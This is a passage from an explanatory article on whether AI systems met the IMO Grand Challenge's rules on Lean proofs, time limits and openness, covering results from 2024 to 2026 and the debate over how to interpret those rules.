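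In a Zulip thread titled *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025), Myers noted that three of the five problems had each taken longer than the 4.5 hours that the IMO allows for three problems. Problem 3 exceeded the limit by half an hour. Only Problems 2 and 5 met it, for 14 points, or 7 counting only Lean proofs.

| Points counted | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Seed-Prover (July 2025) | Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) |
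|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| Complete solutions only | 28 | 28 | 35 |
| Complete solutions in Lean | 21 | 21 | 28 |
| In Lean and within 4.5 hours | At most 14 | At most 7 | 7 |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |

The December run also came five months after the contest, so it couldn't have met the rule on early release. *Seed-Prover 1.5* states that the IMO problems had no chance of leaking into the system's training data, but doesn't explain why. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it.

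When the Lean user Bas Spitters asked where to download Seed-Prover, Zheng Yuan, one of its developers, replied that it wasn't open source. ByteDance planned to offer access over the internet instead. The developers call the Lean tactic `native_decide` "unsafe" and say they didn't use it in their proofs of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. They don't say the same of the IMO proofs, and the announcement links only to the Putnam ones.

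### Why time was harder than openness

The time limit was the hardest of the challenge's technical rules to meet. AlphaProof had already shown in 2024 that a system could find its own answers and prove them in Lean without needing partial credit. Lean still lacked geometry, but that gap looked easier to close. By December 2025, Buzzard thought Lean could handle the statements and proofs of many IMO geometry problems.

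Lean proofs take a long time to find partly because of their length. ByteDance Seed estimates that one line of ordinary mathematics becomes 4 to 10 lines of formal code. Combinatorics proofs are especially laborious to write in Lean, even for people. Myers wrote Lean solutions to the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof had missed. The solution to Problem 5 was longer than any IMO solution then in mathlib's archive or Compfiles, and the solution to Problem 3 was longer still. Problem 1 of 2025 was also combinatorics, and it took both versions of Seed-Prover the longest of the five problems they solved.

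The rules allow unlimited computing within the 4.5 hours, but adding chips may not be enough to meet that limit. Seed-Prover 1.5 used about 20 days of work by one Nvidia H20 chip on each IMO problem. Fitting that into 4.5 hours would take a little over 100 chips, which ByteDance could afford, if the work could be fully divided among them. But some steps have to happen in order. The system can't split up a difficult lemma before it has written the outline that contains it, or repair an outline before it finds which lemma is false. Extra computing also brings diminishing returns. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 past Putnam problems, the number solved rose only with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling added about the same number of problems.

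Better methods cut the time needed to solve IMO Problems 1, 3 and 4 roughly tenfold between July and December 2025. On the 2025 Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, nine of them within four hours each. These results made the IMO's time limit look within reach.

Openness required no such progress, since either company could have published its code and model weights before the contest. The AIMO Prize, a separate competition, offers $5 million for the first open-source AI to reach gold level at the IMO, and Rute pointed out that AlphaProof was ineligible because it was closed. Some weaker provers were open, including Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 86 of the PutnamBench problems, compared with 580 for the full Seed-Prover 1.5 system. Releasing a much stronger prover would presumably have helped competitors catch up.

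However, whether a winner meets the demand to be easy to reproduce depends partly on how much computing it needs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* puts AlphaProof's computing on PutnamBench at about 500 days per problem on one Google TPU chip, so few outsiders could have rerun it at that scale even with the code. Seed-Prover 1.5 needed about 10 days per problem on one H20 chip for the same set. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but a well-funded university group could probably afford to check a result that needed about as much computing as Seed-Prover 1.5's.

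## Gold medals in ordinary language, the 2026 results and the dispute over what counts

While Lean provers spent days on single problems, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold at the 2025 IMO within the contest's time limit. But their systems were closed, and they read and answered the problems in English without using Lean. In 2021, Selsam had expected the committee to accept an ordinary-language win. Buzzard, another founder, took a much stricter view after the results.

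### The 2025 golds

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. According to the announcement, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score.

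Google followed two days later with the same score for Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model. The company said the model had worked entirely in natural language and within the 4.5-hour limit (The Express Tribune). The IMO's own coordinators graded these solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

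OpenAI's score is less certain. Myers, who was at the event, said in a Zulip thread titled *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* that he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators there had assessed OpenAI's proofs (Jiang, 2025). OpenAI would have missed gold with one point fewer. One participant in the thread thought the proofs were so hard to read that their score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Andy Jiang, who started the thread, had skimmed some and thought they were quite clear.

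Official grading confirmed Google's score, but Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing a company used, whether people helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the result. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* included both his statement and a warning from Terence Tao that what an AI can do depends on how people test it.

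Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had contacted the company months before the 2025 results and offered to provide Lean versions of the problems immediately after the competition. OpenAI declined because it wasn't planning to use Lean. This supports Myers's belief that the organisers were ready to supply official Lean statements. But Buzzard had emailed the same organisers to suggest an official Lean translation and never got an answer.

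### The strict reading and the loose one

On the day of Google's announcement, Kunvar Thaman started a Zulip thread titled *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025). Thaman was impressed but didn't think a proprietary model could qualify for the Grand Challenge. A participant called Ad Astra suggested that the committee could relax the open-source rule a bit and perhaps compromise on Lean too. Ad Astra imagined that the founders had wanted a gold medal won by methods others could verify and reproduce, and that open source was only one way to achieve this.

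Buzzard rejected this, writing that the challenge was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods" and that he was interested in promoting both. Wieser, from the AlphaProof team, didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions, especially given the open-source requirement.

Selsam's remarks of May 2021, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, support a looser reading. Rute had suggested that the main question was whether a computer could get a gold medal, and what that would take. Selsam agreed, and would "bet the IMO-GC committee will agree that the grand challenge has been won" if a team won by reading and writing ordinary language, without using Lean. Selsam still thought the open-source rule was ideal, but feared it might not be feasible if the winner was an organisation's one-off billion-dollar model, in which case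 the founders would "have to adjust the rules". Selsam also considered an honour code for entrants whose systems nobody could package and run independently.

The wording of the IMO Grand Challenge rules page supports Selsam's view of Lean. The founders first defined the challenge as building an AI that can win a gold medal. They then proposed the formal-to-formal version "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules", which makes Lean a means of scoring. Buzzard's aim of promoting proof assistants may well have motivated some of the founders, but it isn't the reason they gave on the page.

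If Lean is only a means of scoring, a trustworthy human verdict could replace it. Ad Astra made a similar argument, noting that the IMO had already verified Google's solutions. The argument works for Google but not for OpenAI, which chose its own graders. Relying on human verdicts also makes the challenge depend on whether the IMO's coordinators are willing to mark an AI's work, and outsiders can't check their marks.

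The case for waiving openness is weaker. Selsam spoke of adjusting the rule, but nobody did. The rule was meant to make the winning method useful to the rest of the field, and the closed systems of 2025 did little to achieve that. OpenAI attributed its result to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", which is too vague for anyone to rebuild the model. Ad Astra proposed that Buzzard and others ask to try Google's model, since the company planned to give some mathematicians early access. Access would have let them test how good the model was at mathematics, but would not have shown them how to build another one.

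Thaman also objected more generally that nobody can waive "pre-agreed" criteria after seeing the results. "Pre-agreed" is too strong for rules that the founders only ever proposed. Selsam's comments also came four years before the golds, so they weren't an attempt to fit the rules to a winner. But Selsam had argued for the formal format on the grounds that people should agree on the scoring before the test, and the founders could have added an ordinary-language track to the page between 2021 and 2025 but didn't. Thaman's objection therefore has some force even against relaxing the Lean rule, although Selsam had said publicly what to expect. It has more force against waiving openness, because Selsam had named a problem there but hadn't offered a new rule.

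Some participants didn't think the formal rules were worth defending. Junyan Xu called the challenge "sort of dead". Carneiro found it funny that Google presented the absence of formal methods as an advantage. Wieser replied that Lean's users were biased, and that the wider public had seen formal language as a strange restriction.

### Money on the verdict

Less than three weeks before the 2025 exams, Buzzard said he was nervous about "possible chaos" in July. He worried that teams using Lean might try several formal versions of a problem until one suited their system, and that teams working in ordinary language might generate 100 solutions and pick the best. He added that "people might have lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether an AI had achieved the Grand Challenge that year.

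The outcome of such a bet would depend heavily on its wording. Google's score should satisfy a bet that an AI would reach gold at the 2025 IMO by any method, but not a bet on the Grand Challenge as written, because Google used neither Lean nor an open system. If a bet left the decision to Buzzard, his comments of 21 July point clearly to "no", although he didn't present them as a formal ruling. A bet that relied on Selsam's 2021 comments would be much harder to settle, because they include a prediction about a committee that was no longer active.

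### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 exams took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). The gold threshold fell back to 29 points, so an AI again needed five complete proofs if it got no partial credit.

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores the following week. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social media app RedNote, entered its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei entered its assistant Celia. AFP reported that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

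These arrangements address some of the complaints from 2025. The grading was official, and the ban on human help covered one of the things Dolinar had said the IMO couldn't vouch for. But AFP's account doesn't specify the time limit or mention the IMO offering companies Lean versions of the problems.

The two winners don't satisfy the Grand Challenge's other rules any better than Google did. The published accounts of their results mention no Lean proofs. A week after the exams, Xiaohongshu's model was still in beta and the company was promising to open-source it "in the near future", as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The founders wanted the release before the exams. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes Huawei's assistant, called Xiaoyi in Chinese, as an agent system that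 draws on openPangu 2.0 Pro, an open-source model. But Selsam took the rule to cover the entire system, so Huawei would also have needed to publish the agent built around the model.

Other people ran their own tests, including Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to four AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. He reported 42 points for all four and concluded that AI had "moved well past IMO math", which seems right as a description of ability.

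### Open weights and partial credit

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding agent, ran a more detailed test on eight models and published the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Each model received a problem in ordinary language and a single instruction to submit its strongest complete solution. The models' only tool was the one for submitting, and Cline checked the records of each run for internet use. Two AI graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked the proofs out of 7 without knowing which model had written them. A third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements.

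Six of the eight models reached the gold threshold, including several with open weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cheapest, at about 12 cents for its best run, compared with $17 for Claude Fable 5. The Grand Challenge requires that outsiders be able to rerun a system, and a low price makes that easier.

These scores include partial credit, which the Grand Challenge doesn't allow. The last column below counts only solutions that earned all 7 points.

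| Model | Marks on Problems 1–6 | Cline's score | Complete solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | 21 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | 21 |
| Gold threshold | – | 29 | 29 |

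Without partial credit, only the two closed American models still score high enough for gold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 falls one point short, as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did in 2024. DeepSeek V4 Flash drops from 30 points to 21 because the other nine came from incomplete solutions.

Those nine points are doubtful even by the IMO's ordinary standards. Myers had pointed out in June 2025 that partial credit on Problems 3 and 6 is generally hard to get, and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. DeepSeek V4 Flash got five of its points on those problems, from AI graders. Cline also ran every model several times and kept the best mark on each problem. Under the procedure Myers recommended, the AI must choose which attempts to submit, and coordinators who marked the human scripts assess them. DeepSeek was only one point above the gold threshold, so it could easily lose its gold under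 that procedure. Kimi K3's score also depended heavily on the method, with 42 points from Das and 35 from Cline.

The release date of Kimi K3's weights is also a problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page scheduled the release for 27 July, 12 days after the first exam, and Willison confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the weights came out that day. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so rerunning the model requires a lot of hardware. The release also came too late for the Grand Challenge, which would in any case require the code as well as the weights.

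### AxiomProver's Lean proofs

Axiom Math had the strongest Lean result of 2026, posting Lean 4 proofs of all six problems by 17 July, the day after the exams ended. Six complete proofs score 42 points even without partial credit. The set includes a proof of Problem 2, a geometry problem, whereas Aristotle and Seed-Prover had no Lean proof of the geometry problem in 2025.

Researchers normally give Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean before looking for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If Axiom Math did the same at the IMO, the system did more work than the challenge requires. But under the challenge's rules, the AI receives a formal statement, and an AI that writes its own could mistranslate the problem.

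Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO shows how easily a translation into Lean could change a problem. Some integers, "not necessarily different", are on a blackboard. A player repeatedly picks two from different places and replaces them with two others. Contestants had to prove, among other things, that the final result doesn't depend on the player's choices. A translator who represented the blackboard as a set would change the game, because a set can't contain the same number twice. Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong game, so someone has to compare the translation with the original problem. Official Lean statements would remove most of this checking.

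The dates alone don't show whether AxiomProver kept to 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, but its performance at the Putnam in December 2025 suggests that it could have come close. An official proctor gave Axiom Math the problems as each part of that exam began. The company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 within the exam time and the other four over the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives times of 110, 185 and 165 minutes for the first three problems. Each is under 4.5 hours, but they total more than seven, so a system would have to work on the problems in parallel to meet the limit.

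AxiomProver more clearly fails the openness condition. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026), which introduced a rival system in January 2026, lists AxiomProver as proprietary, along with Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5. There is no sign that Axiom Math made AxiomProver open before the IMO.

Liu's system, Numina-Lean-Agent, comes closer to meeting the openness condition. Its code was public six months before the 2026 exams, and it had produced Lean proofs of all 12 Putnam problems. However, it runs on the closed models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, so an outsider can rerun it only as long as those companies keep offering the same models. Since nobody can download these models, the agent also has to contact them over the internet, which the challenge prohibits during the contest. An open-weight model could in principle replace them, but the agent would probably perform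 worse.

No system with code or weights openly released before 15 July 2026 is known to have reached a gold-medal score in Lean within the time limit. AxiomProver came closest, clearly failing only the openness rule.

### The AIMO Prize

The $5 million AIMO Prize, like the Grand Challenge, requires openness, but it doesn't supply formal statements of the problems, so entrants can work entirely in ordinary language. In Xu's view, the AIMO Prize became a real competition while the Grand Challenge faded away.

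The $5 million prize belongs to a $10 million programme to encourage open-source models. In their closing-day statement in 2025, the IMO's organisers announced an update on the prize, with a video presentation by NemoSkills, that year's winning team. NemoSkills had won a smaller award, and the $5 million was still on offer that summer. Jiang thought it was unclear whether the organisers would accept a formal-to-formal solution. If they wouldn't, a system built to the Grand Challenge's rules could win it and still be ineligible for the money.

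By 2026 the $5 million prize looked much easier to win than the Grand Challenge. An open model doesn't need to write Lean to win it, or to solve five problems completely if the graders award partial credit. In Cline's test, three open-weight models scored within about a point of the threshold, and Kimi K3 scored well above it. A test in which AI graders mark the best of several attempts wouldn't justify awarding the prize, but a proper test would now cost very little to run.
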